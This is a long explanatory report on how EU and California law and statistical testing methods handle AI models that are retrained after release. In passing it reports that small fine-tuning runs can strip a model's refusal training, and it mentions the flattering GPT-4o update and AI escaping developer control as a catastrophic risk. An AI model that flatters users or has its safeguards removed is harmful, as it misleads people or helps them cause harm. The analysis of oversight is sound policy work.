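The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, is binding law that applies from 20 January 2027. It permits some learning in use. For example, a packing robot might adjust its grip as it handles more boxes and use a camera system to stop its arm when a worker comes close. The grip may improve through learning as long as the arm stays within its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety function in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may alter settings or rules,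 even during a learning phase, if this could lead to a hazardous situation. The robot therefore must not learn from harmless near misses to let people come closer.

The regulation requires manufacturers to involve a notified body in approving safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", rather than approving them alone. If the body has examined and certified a type, the manufacturer must tell it about later modifications that may affect conformity, and such modifications need an addition to the certificate. The regulation also requires a log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, kept for five years after each upload, and data on the system's safety-related decisions, kept for one year.

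The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear for a model that learned at the factory and then stays fixed. On a narrow reading, the term excludes such a model, and a manufacturer could avoid the stricter route by freezing the model. On a broad reading, it covers any safety component whose behaviour comes from machine learning. The broad reading fits the risk better, because a frozen model can still fail to recognise a worker in unusual clothing. But the narrow reading is closer to the term's ordinary meaning, so a manufacturer would be wise to ask a notified body before relying on either.

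### Whether other sectors should do the same

One argument for fixed versions is that they leave good records, but a provider can get most of this benefit by saving copies of a model that keeps learning. If a recruitment system learned every day and the provider saved its parameters every night, an applicant rejected in March could still have the decision re-examined with the March model. The provider would still need a way to test each version before use.

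Testing before use matters most where one error can kill someone before anyone has time to correct it, as with a landing aid, an emergency brake, or some medical devices, such as one that adjusts a drug dose automatically. It matters less for the triage model, as long as nurses remain willing to overrule it. In recruitment, errors are rarely fatal but can go unnoticed for years. Applicants don't see how others were ranked, so the provider can't count on complaints to reveal that the model has drifted.

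Blocking a spam filter from learning in use would probably do more harm than good. Senders change their methods daily, so if each update took 12 weeks, the filter would always be out of date. A user can also usually recover a message that was wrongly filtered.

Even in a dangerous product, the block need not cover every learned function. The packing robot can learn its grip because a separate, fixed safety function limits what the arm can do. A hospital could use the same arrangement if a model learned how to order routine appointments while fixed rules sent every emergency to a doctor. The triage model can't easily be divided in this way. A fixed rule on oxygen levels catches some emergencies, but the model has to recognise the others, and the company would want to keep training it to do that.

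## General-purpose models, which mostly have no certificate

A general-purpose model usually has no approval, so its developer can't lose the benefit of one by retraining it, as the maker of a triage model or a landing aid can. The EU and California instead require developers to document, assess and report on their models, and further training can create more of these duties.

The AI Act's test for a substantial modification is hard to apply to general-purpose systems because, as CERRE points out, they generally have no assessed baseline.

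Providers of general-purpose models must document the model, summarise its training content, inform companies that build on it and follow a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵.

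The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who has these duties after a model changes. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out measures that developers of systemic-risk models can adopt to show compliance. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, imposes separate duties on developers of the largest models.

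| Text | Legal force | What further training can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Binding; the Commission can impose fines since 2 August 2026 | Updated documents, continued risk assessment, duties for some modifiers |
| European Commission guidelines | Not binding | Provider status for a modifier, on the Commission's reading |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary | A full risk assessment before the changed model's release |
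| SB 53 | Binding in California | A new public report |

### When the original developer trains further

The Commission considers a model to begin with its large pre-training run, the initial training on a huge body of data that gives the model its general abilities. Any later training by the same provider, before or after release, produces a further stage of the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) stresses that this holds however much compute the provider uses. On this reading, the flattering version of GPT-4o from April 2025 was the same model as the version OpenAI restored three days later.

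The provider's duties therefore continue rather than restart. The provider has to keep the documentation up to date, apply its copyright policy to the new training data and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing that risk.

This broad idea of a model also affects deadlines. Providers that released a model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance, and the Commission says this covers the model throughout its life. A developer that released a model in June 2025 and trained it much further in 2026 would still seem to have until August 2027. If it instead did a new pre-training run, the resulting model would have to comply from its release.

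Further training can also move a model into the stricter class. Suppose a provider used 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model and plans to use 2 × 10²⁴ more in reinforcement learning. The total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold for presumed systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the threshold, which may be before the new training starts. Its compute estimate must include the compute used to generate private training examples, even those later discarded, but can leave out the compute used for testing.

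### When someone else trains the model

A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission uses compute as an indication of such a change, and a modifier normally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than one third of the compute that went into the original model.

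For many large language models, the guidelines give a simple approximation of training compute:

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and a hospital then fine-tunes it on 20,000 questions and answers from its archive. These average 500 tokens each, for a total of 10 million tokens.

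| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold | One third of the original training | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Hospital's fine-tuning | 6 × 70 billion × 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The hospital's fine-tuning is 500,000 times below the threshold. To reach it, the hospital would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original amount.

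The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of text takes more compute in a larger model. Under a fixed compute threshold, someone modifying a large model would become a provider after training it on less text than someone modifying a small one. Under the relative threshold, someone who modifies a 7-billion-parameter model that was also trained on 15 trillion tokens would become a provider at the same 5 trillion tokens.

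A modifier may not know how much compute the original training took. If it can't be expected to know and can't estimate the figure, the Commission substitutes one of two values:

- about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk, which is a third of the 10²⁵ threshold for that class;
- about 3.3 × 10²² operations for other general-purpose models, which is a third of the 10²³ that the Commission uses as a rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose.

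The substitute threshold can be much stricter than the true one. The 70-billion-parameter model's training compute is below 10²⁵, so the lower substitute applies unless the Commission has designated it as a systemic-risk model. This substitute is about 63 times lower than the true threshold, and a modifier would reach it after training on about 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. Customers who modify a model can therefore come under the law sooner if its developer keeps the training figures secret. The hospital would still be about 8,000 times below the substitute.

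It isn't always clear who the modifier is. Many suppliers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service while the parameters stay on the supplier's computers. The Commission says control over the parameters may be an important factor in such cases, so the supplier might count as the modifier. The guidelines also don't explain how to add up successive changes. If two companies modify the 70-billion-parameter model one after the other, each using 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, neither exceeds a third of the original compute, but together they use almost half.

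A modifier that becomes a provider usually has limited duties. It must document its own changes, and its copyright policy and public summary need to cover only the data it used. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The duties are much heavier if the original model had systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified one has it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report incidents. The European Commission's *General FAQ* mentions only the duty to document the modification, so it is incomplete for a company modifying one of the most capable models.

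The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, but expects more to reach it as modifiers use more compute. The compute thresholds may also change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of them among the year's priorities. In July 2026, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10²³ as the indicative compute minimum for a general-purpose model.

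### Whether compute can stand for a change in safety

Compute measures the amount of training, but a little training can greatly change a model's safety. In one of the fine-tuning experiments, 100 harmless examples undid much of a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. If each example had 500 tokens, the same fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 2.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, one hundred-millionth of the threshold.

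Endal, Vcric and colleagues, compliance professionals who advise or run companies that use AI, make this criticism in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (2025). They add that modifiers often can't estimate the compute without information from the original developer. The Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities.

In principle, the guidelines' wider test deals with this problem. The one-third compute threshold is only an indication, and a modification that uses little compute could still make someone a provider by significantly changing the model's systemic risk. A company that fine-tuned one of the most capable models until it helped users make biological weapons would be a strong candidate. But the FAQ says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and mentions only the compute threshold, so a modifier could reasonably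 conclude that it has nothing else to check.

The wider test also catches few dangerous changes to less capable models. Suppose someone fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model and it stops refusing requests for help with fraud. Its generality and capabilities are much the same. The Act reserves "systemic risk" for risks specific to the most capable models, so helping with fraud probably doesn't count as a change in systemic risk either. The modifier would then have no duties as a model provider, even though the model had become more dangerous.

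One argument for the compute threshold is that a small company can apply it before training. Under a test based on behaviour, every hospital or software firm that fine-tuned a model might have to run safety evaluations to find out whether the rules applied to it. The Commission also places duties on large-scale modifiers of systemic-risk models because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how so much training will change the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of changes that use less compute, including the removal of safeguards. The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, makes that expectation explicit by requiring safeguards to withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning.

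This division of duties is sensible for the most capable models, at least if their developers can build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. For less capable models, the original provider has no equivalent duty, so a modification that takes little compute can remove a model's safeguards without anyone having to assess the result. The threshold is a workable way to decide who has to keep documents, but falling below it doesn't show that a modified model is still safe.

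Endal and colleagues describe two ways for a modifier to handle the uncertainty. It can document every modification as though the duties applied, or document only those that cross the compute threshold or clearly change the model's behaviour, generality or risk. Documenting every modification is more cautious and adds little work for the hospital, which would need records of its training data, settings and tests anyway if the fine-tuned assistant began to give bad advice.

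### When the Code of Practice requires a fresh assessment

The Code's safety chapter applies to developers that sign it and have models with systemic risk. Endal and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral among the companies that have committed to the Code. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and, according to the Commission, may receive more requests for information, including about changes to its models.

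Under the Code, a developer publishes or shares two kinds of document. Its framework describes how it manages systemic risk in general. Its Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office, explains why a particular model's risks are acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

Samwald and colleagues set out two levels of testing. In the lighter one, the developer runs evaluations such as automated tests throughout the model's life. The developer chooses what triggers them, such as a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development or wider access for users, and explains the choice in the framework.

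A full assessment has four steps. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and begins again. It can reuse parts of an earlier assessment that still fit the model. The Code requires a full assessment on three occasions:

- before the developer first puts the model on the market;
- when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety;
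- at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with some exceptions.

The Code's examples of the second occasion include further training after pre-training, if it materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. They also include new tools and more computing power per answer, so a developer may have to reassess a model even if its parameters haven't changed. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment and update the Model Report before releasing the changed model.

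The six-month rule helps catch small changes that add up. Suppose a developer releases a reinforcement-learning update every month that raises the model's score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge by two points. The model scored 45 at its last full assessment, and the developer's next risk level begins at 60. Each update may seem immaterial on its own, but after six the score is 57. A full assessment at that point would have to cover whether three points is still an adequate safety margin. CERRE proposed a similar periodic review for certified high-risk systems, but the AI Act doesn't currently require one.

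A developer can skip the six-month update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model meets the Code's criteria for being at least as safe as a reference model. The exception for an imminent successor saves work, but the older model may stay in use after the successor arrives.

The Model Report also has to describe, in general terms, how the developer intends to train the model further over the next six months and how future versions may differ. This somewhat resembles an FDA change plan, but nobody authorises the description, and the Code doesn't require the developer to list each change with a test that it must pass. The AI Office receives an updated report within five business days after the developer confirms it, so the changed model may already be in use when officials first read about it. They may have to wait up to 15 business days for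 the full report if the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and receives a shorter interim report.

The developer also decides for itself whether a change is material. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter users clearly changes how a model tends to behave, but the developer could argue that flattery has nothing to do with the systemic risks in its Model Report. The AI Office can question that decision. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify.

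The Code restricts development as well as release, which makes it stricter in this respect than most rules for certified products. A company can usually satisfy those rules by keeping a bad version off the market. Signatories to the Code agree to continue developing a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. If a lighter test during training shows that a model is about to exceed an acceptable level of risk, the developer must address the risk before continuing, even if it doesn't plan to release that version.

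### Trying out an update on users

Developers often test a new version on real people before its full release. According to CERRE, they may put it on a public comparison site, give it to a random share of users, or offer a private preview to selected customers. As with high-risk systems, it can be unclear whether such a trial counts as research or as release. High-risk systems have a special route for real-world trials, but general-purpose models don't seem to have an equivalent.

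The answer could affect when the developer must complete any full assessment the Code requires. If sending 1% of users to a retrained model counts as making the change available on the market, the assessment has to come before the trial. If it counts as research, the developer could run the trial first and use the results in the assessment. Running the trial first would produce better evidence about ordinary use, but for a developer with tens of millions of users, it would expose hundreds of thousands of people to a model whose most serious risks had not yet been fully assessed.

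### New reports under California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a developer trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then added 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would make it a frontier model.

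California's frontier AI law probably does not cover a company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model. Whether a company counts as a frontier developer depends on the computing power it has itself used or intends to use, and a typical fine-tuner uses very little. The wording is not entirely clear, because the definition of a frontier model also counts the computing power used in the original training run.

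A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model escaping its developer's control.

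The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers have to explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a new report. One developer might set a limit on added compute, while another might look for higher scores on tests of dangerous abilities. A compute limit would miss a change that used little compute and removed safeguards. The tests might miss it too if they measured only what the model can do and not whether it would help with dangerous requests.

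A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so its criterion for when a model is substantially modified has some legal weight. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, and California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations. The developer can change its criterion, but if the change is material, it must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may have no stated criterion for judging a smaller developer's decision not to report.

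SB 53 is clearer than EU law about trials before release. Giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation isn't deployment, so it doesn't require a transparency report. That exception is harder to apply when a developer sends ordinary users to a new version that they use mainly to get work done. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models used only inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A retrained model can therefore appear in a confidential summary before the public hears of it.

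### Certified products built on these models

A company can stay far below the one-third threshold and still need a conformity assessment, because the duties for models and for products are separate. In an example from CERRE, a company uses a general-purpose system to build a tool that ranks job applicants. It changes no parameters and supplies only a prompt, a job description and a batch of CVs. The company still becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose.

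The result is less certain if the company merely gives all its staff a general assistant and some people in HR use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. CERRE worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary AI users into providers of high-risk systems. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. If the final guidelines keep this position, providers of general assistants will have a strong reason to exclude recruitment and similar uses in their terms.

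The same update can also be treated differently under the two sets of rules. Suppose a developer trains its general-purpose model further and sends the new version to the maker of the ranking tool. Under the Commission's guidelines, the new version is still the same model, and the developer needs no approval. For the toolmaker, the update may be a substantial modification, as in CERRE's example of the retailer's recruitment system.

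The AI Act requires the developer to maintain up-to-date documentation for companies that build on the model, although some open-source developers are exempt. From this documentation, the toolmaker can learn that the model has changed and what the new version's general abilities and limits are, but not how well the ranking tool works with it. The toolmaker has to test that itself, and it needs to keep access to the old version long enough to compare the two.

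## Testing the retrained model and withdrawing it if it fails

The triage company can test version 2 in much the same order whether the results go to a notified body, to the FDA or only into its own files:

1. Before training, it fixes the reference version, the measures, the margins and the patient groups.
2. It tests the candidate on patients whose records played no part in training or in choosing among candidates.
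3. It runs the reference version on the same patients and compares the two case by case.
4. It releases the candidate, rejects it or asks clinicians to decide, according to the limits from step 1.
5. It starts with a few hospitals and extends the release if the results hold up.
6. It monitors both the results and the kinds of patients coming in.
7. It returns to the approved version if the new one breaches a limit.

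The margins are set before the test because a company that already knows its new version misses two more emergencies in every 100 than the old one will find it easier to believe that three would be acceptable. The size of a margin should depend on the harm it allows. If the hospitals using the model see 10,000 emergencies a year in patients over 85, a margin of one percentage point allows up to 100 more missed emergencies a year in that group.

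### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test checks whether a new version is worse than a reference version by less than a stated margin. Let p_ref be the share of emergencies the reference version catches, p_new the share the candidate catches, and δ the margin. The test starts from the assumption that the candidate is too much worse, and the data have to rule this out:

$$H_0:\ p_{new} - p_{ref} \le -\delta \qquad\qquad H_1:\ p_{new} - p_{ref} > -\delta$$

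If both versions rate the same n emergencies, the result depends on two counts. Let b be the number that only the reference version caught, and c the number that only the candidate caught. With a reasonably large sample, the candidate passes at the 5% level if

$$\frac{c-b}{n} \;-\; 1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(c-b)^2/n\,}}{n} \;>\; -\delta$$

The first term is the measured difference. The second is an allowance for chance, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

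Suppose each version catches 1,800 of 2,000 emergencies, including 100 that the other misses. The measured difference is zero, and the left side comes to about −1.2 percentage points. The candidate passes if the margin is two points but fails if it is one. Failing means only that 2,000 emergencies are too few to rule out a one-point loss, not that the candidate is worse. To have an 80% chance of passing with a one-point margin when the versions are equally good, the company would need about 6,200 emergencies. If the versions differed on only 1% of emergencies instead of 10%, about 620 would be enough.

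An ordinary significance test is no substitute, because it can fail to detect a decline when the sample is small. Suppose the company tried both versions on 100 emergencies, and the candidate missed eight that the old version caught but caught two that the old version missed. The candidate's detection rate would be six percentage points lower, yet the usual test for paired results would report no significant difference (p = 0.11). If that result counted as proof of safety, a company could make it easier to pass by testing fewer cases.

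Requiring a pass in every patient group makes false approval less likely, but it also means rejecting more good versions. If an equally good version had an 80% chance of passing in each of six groups, and the results were independent, it would pass all six only about 26% of the time. The company therefore has to collect enough cases from its smallest groups before it starts, or accept wider margins for those groups and say so.

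### Equal scores with different errors

Two versions can have the same accuracy and still fail different patients. Suppose each rates 90 of 100 patients correctly:

| | Version 2 right | Version 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 right | 85 | 5 |
| Version 1 wrong | 5 | 5 |

For five percent of patients, version 1's rating was right and version 2's was wrong, and for another five percent the reverse was true. Of the 90 patients whom version 1 rated correctly, version 2 rated five wrongly, or one in 18. Nurses who have learned when to overrule version 1 won't know where version 2 fails, so these new errors may do more harm than the old ones did.

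Retraining can change many of a model's individual answers even when its overall accuracy changes little. In the preprint *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on medical exam questions. Its accuracy on other subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7% of its answers on those subjects went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The company can set a separate limit on b, the number of new errors. It can also have doctors read each of those cases, because a missed heart attack and a missed broken wrist each add one to b.

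### Small losses that add up

If the margin allows each update to be slightly less accurate than the version before it, small losses can add up. CERRE's proposed periodic review is meant to catch this problem. Suppose version 1 is right for 90% of patients and each update may lose one percentage point. After ten updates, the model may be right for only 80%, although every update passed. If each update is compared with version 1 instead, the tenth must still be right for at least 89%. A statistical test can still occasionally pass a version that falls below this limit, but the permitted loss no longer grows with each update.

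Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep", because each drug in a series can be acceptably close to the one before it while the final drug is much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied it for medical AI in 2021. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes their work as treating approval as a continuing series of statistical tests on batches of labelled data. They compared simple approval policies, which don't control errors over the whole series, with two that do, one by limiting the number of bad approvals and the other by limiting their share of all approvals.

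Such a limit is needed because the risk of approving a harmful update grows with repeated testing. If each test wrongly passes a harmful update 5% of the time, and the company proposes 20 harmful updates over the years, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%. Under the controlled policies, each test uses up part of a total allowance for errors, and good outcomes can restore some of it. In the simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under the simple policies, while the controlled ones limited it and still approved most of the useful updates. Their guarantees assume that the patient population and the source of the data stay the same, which a hospital can't promise.

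Comparing each version with a fixed reference can also hide a drop from one version to the next. If version 5 reaches 94%, version 6 could fall to 89.5% and still pass against version 1. Afdideh and colleagues therefore used two comparisons when they tried AEGIS on a model that outlines brain tumours in MRI scans. They scored each version from 0 to 1 by how well its outline overlapped the correct one. The reference version scored 0.726, so with a margin of 0.05 the floor was 0.676.

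The first two retrained versions fell below the floor. The seventh scored 0.742 and became the released version. The eighth scored 0.723, well above the floor, but AEGIS rejected it for scoring lower than the seventh, and rejected the next four for the same reason. The comparison with the released version had no margin. If the seventh version's score was partly luck, every later version was held to an inflated standard, so a small tolerance would have been sensible in this comparison too.

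### Choosing and judging on the same data

Repeated use of one test set makes new versions look better than they are. Suppose the company trains 20 candidates that are all as good as version 1 and tests them on the same 2,000 emergencies. If each candidate disagrees with version 1 as often as in the earlier example, chance typically moves its measured difference by about 0.7 percentage points up or down. Assuming these chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will look about 1.3 points better than version 1, but this advantage will disappear on new patients. The company can easily produce 20 candidates without meaning to, because the same training recipe can give different models from run to run.

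A team that tests one candidate a year and adjusts its methods after each result is also slowly fitting the model to the test set, even though the test patients' data is never used for training.

The standard remedy is to choose among candidate models using one set of patients, then test the chosen model once on another set. Reusing the second set requires a stricter test, so testing on new patients is usually cheaper. Usama and Qadir calculate how much stricter the test must be when each release decision depends on the same data. With four candidates per round, 64 possible paths lead to the model promoted in the third round, so the permitted error rate for that round must be divided by 64.

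In *BRIDGE*, an October 2026 preprint, Sunaryono measured how often choosing a model and judging it on the same data gives a misleading result. In each trial, a program picked the best of typically 173 alternatives to the current model, using 1,800 labelled cases. A simple rule accepted that alternative if it beat the current model on those same cases. Sunaryono then compared the two models on data set aside from the start, and counted a "false improvement" if the accepted one was no better there.

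BRIDGE is a stricter acceptance rule. It splits the labelled cases into three parts, uses two to choose an alternative and the third to test it, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. It then resamples the combined results 20,000 times and accepts the update only if the gain exceeds 0.5 percentage points in at least 95% of the resamples.

| Data | False improvements under the simple rule | False improvements under BRIDGE |
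|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 19.1% | 1.1% |
| 1,400 synthetic tasks | 20.7% | 1.7% |
| 12 clinical tasks | 20.0% | 0% |
| 39 supporting datasets | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 14 further public datasets | 25.6% | 1.0% |

The percentages refer to the updates that each rule accepted. Small gains were the least reliable. Among accepted updates that appeared better by half a point or less, 38% to 64% were false improvements, depending on the data. Among those that appeared better by more than two points, at most 4% were.

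BRIDGE avoids these errors partly by rejecting good updates. On the 11 new datasets, for every 100 decisions, it accepted 24.9 updates that really were better by more than half a point, while the simple rule accepted 59.5. Most of the benefit came from requiring clear evidence of a gain rather than from separating choosing from judging. When Sunaryono dropped the separation on those datasets but kept the resampling and the half-point minimum, the rate of false improvements was 2.7%, not significantly different from BRIDGE's 1.1%.

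The clinical evaluation is weaker than the zero in the table suggests. Sunaryono used existing records from six sources, including screening mammography, intensive care and two large American health surveys, and counted one correctly flagged patient as worth four false alarms. BRIDGE accepted 1,199 updates, and none was a false improvement. There were 453 false improvements under the simple rule, but all of them came from the two surveys. When Sunaryono treated the six sources as the independent units, the difference between the rules was no longer significant (p = 0.17). An earlier run on the same tasks, with a different measure, had also failed its pre-set criterion.

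"Improvement" needs some care here too, because for every 1,000 patients, the accepted updates flagged about 91 more who had the condition but also 197 more who didn't. This raised the total flagged from 98 to 386. Much of the gain came from lowering a decision threshold that nobody had set for the clinical purpose. With balanced accuracy, which gives sick and healthy patients equal total weight, the simple rule almost never went wrong and BRIDGE had nothing to fix.

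The alternatives in these trials were different thresholds and mixtures of models that the program had already trained, mostly on tables of data. The results are therefore evidence about a rule for accepting changes, and only indirectly about further training. BRIDGE also uses a single overall score. If retraining corrected the ratings of 1 in 250 patients, all of them women with heart attacks, accuracy would rise by only 0.4 points and the update would fail. A company would need a separate rule to accept repairs of that kind.

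### Labelling only the disagreements

To find out which version is right, doctors usually have to review cases, and this is the expensive part of testing. Balachandran reduces the work by using the fact that two versions can differ in accuracy only where they disagree. If ρ is the share of such cases and Δ the loss in accuracy, then

$$|\Delta| \le \rho$$

Balachandran's procedure, DISCERN, first runs both versions on incoming cases without labels. If the company tolerates a loss of one percentage point and can show that the versions disagree on less than 1% of patients, it needs no labels. Otherwise, reviewers label a random sample of the disagreements until the data support concluding either that the loss is smaller than the tolerance or that the new version is worse. If the versions disagree on 10% of patients, this takes roughly a tenth as many labels as an ordinary random sample.

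The preprint tests the method on 715 pairs of old and new classifiers for text, documents and images, and on 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the main experiment, DISCERN raised an alarm in 651 of 660 trials in which accuracy had fallen by at least two points, and never when the new version was as good or better. Of the 1,672 trials with updates that should have passed, 56% needed no labels. When the disagreement rate was too high for that, the median was 327 labels, versus 2,906 for random sampling.

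Many of these updates were easy cases. Balachandran retrained or compressed only the final part of a classifier, and the median disagreement for the harmless types of update was at most 0.05%. Fine-tuning a whole language model changes far more of its answers. The disagreement rate reached 31% among Balachandran's language models, and ordinary fine-tuning usually changed a tenth or more of the answers in Usama and Qadir's experiments. A company that fine-tunes an assistant for nurses is therefore unlikely to pass without labels.

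The guarantee also requires the company to decide which cases to label before it knows how they turned out. If it reviews patients because somebody complained, the sample will contain too many errors and the result will be unreliable. The patients must also keep coming from the same population. When Balachandran made the data shift in sudden bursts, the method's 95% interval missed its target at some point in 15.9% of trials. When the calculation was restarted every 2,000 cases, the interval missed in 6.5% of those shorter periods. The verdict is based on an average, so the company won't detect a loss in one group unless it has named that group and tested it separately.

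Balachandran extends the guarantee to a series of updates by dividing one error budget among them, and presents this as control of bio-creep. This keeps false verdicts from accumulating, but losses can still add up over ten updates even if every verdict is correct, because each verdict allows a loss of up to the tolerance against the version then in use. To limit the total loss, the company should run DISCERN with the certified version as the reference, although the new and certified versions will disagree more over the years, which will raise the cost of labelling.

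### Changes outside the intended area

Retraining usually has a specific target. The triage company might want to correct the ratings of patients with chest pain without changing anyone else's. A test of overall accuracy can't show whether the retraining did this. The overall disagreement rate can't either, because the company wants the chest-pain ratings to change.

Usama and Qadir propose that the developer define the target area, which they call a declared change envelope, before training and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the definition so that nobody can redraw it later. After training, the developer runs the old and new versions on cases outside the envelope and measures how often their answers differ. This share, called the leakage, can be measured without labels because the developer checks only whether the answer changed, not whether it was right. The resulting "certificate"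 has no legal standing. It is a statistical statement, for instance that leakage is below 5%, with a stated chance of error.

Their main test data were 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from 11 subject areas. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for medicine, for law, and for a new rule on sorting news articles. None of these updates stayed within its area:

| Update to Qwen2.5-7B | Answers changed outside the area | With anchoring |
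|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Legal questions | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| News-sorting rule | 21.8% | 1.6% |

Processing the questions in different batches, with no training, changed 0.7% of the answers, so the other changes came from the updates. Only about a third of the answers that the medical update changed were medical.

Anchoring trains the model on the new task while keeping its probabilities close to the old version's on a sample of other questions in the same format. Common alternatives, such as training less or mixing in old examples, either left too much leakage or undid much of the intended change. With anchoring, the medical, legal and news updates to both models qualified for a 5% certificate after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled questions. Versions retrained from new random starts passed again on questions the researchers had kept back. But anchoring reduced Qwen's gain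 on the full set of medical questions from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2.

The method also covers a series of updates. After four ordinary updates, Qwen gave a different answer from the original while outside every declared area on 19.0% of all questions. After four anchored updates, the figure was 4.3%. The guaranteed limit is the sum of the limits for each update, so after 20 updates with a limit of 5% each, it reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

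For a triage model, 5% would be a generous limit, since it lets the urgency level change for one in 20 patients the company didn't mean to affect. An average can also hide a high rate of change in one group. One update that taught Qwen altered facts changed only 5.3% of answers outside its area, but about nine in ten answers on closely related subjects. Usama and Qadir recommend declaring and testing such groups separately. The method also counts a corrected error outside the area as leakage, and it doesn't measure whether the changes inside the area are good, which requires a labelled test.

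This test doesn't yet work for open conversation. When the researchers reran the unchanged models with a different batch size, 21% of Qwen's chat responses and 11% of Llama's changed in substance. With that much variation before any retraining, no update could qualify, even if the limit were 10%. An assistant that answers nurses in free text would need a different test, such as one that checks only whether it recommended a drug dose.

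### Failures too rare to find by testing

Some failures are so harmful that even a few would be too many. Suppose the company tests version 2 on 3,000 independent emergencies of the most dangerous kind, and it never assigns the lowest urgency level. The true failure rate may still not be zero. With no failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper bound is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

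With no failures in 3,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, or one in 1,000. If hospitals see 200,000 such emergencies a year, this result is compatible with up to about 200 failures a year. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the company would need 3 million tests without a failure.

The test cases must also be independent of each other and resemble real use. Three thousand slight rewordings of 100 cases provide little more evidence than the original 100. For severe harms, it is therefore better to search for failures with hard or hostile inputs than to add more ordinary patients. Such a search can reveal a failure but can't show how often it happens, so the company also needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model, such as the fixed rule for low oxygen levels.

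### Reaching a decision

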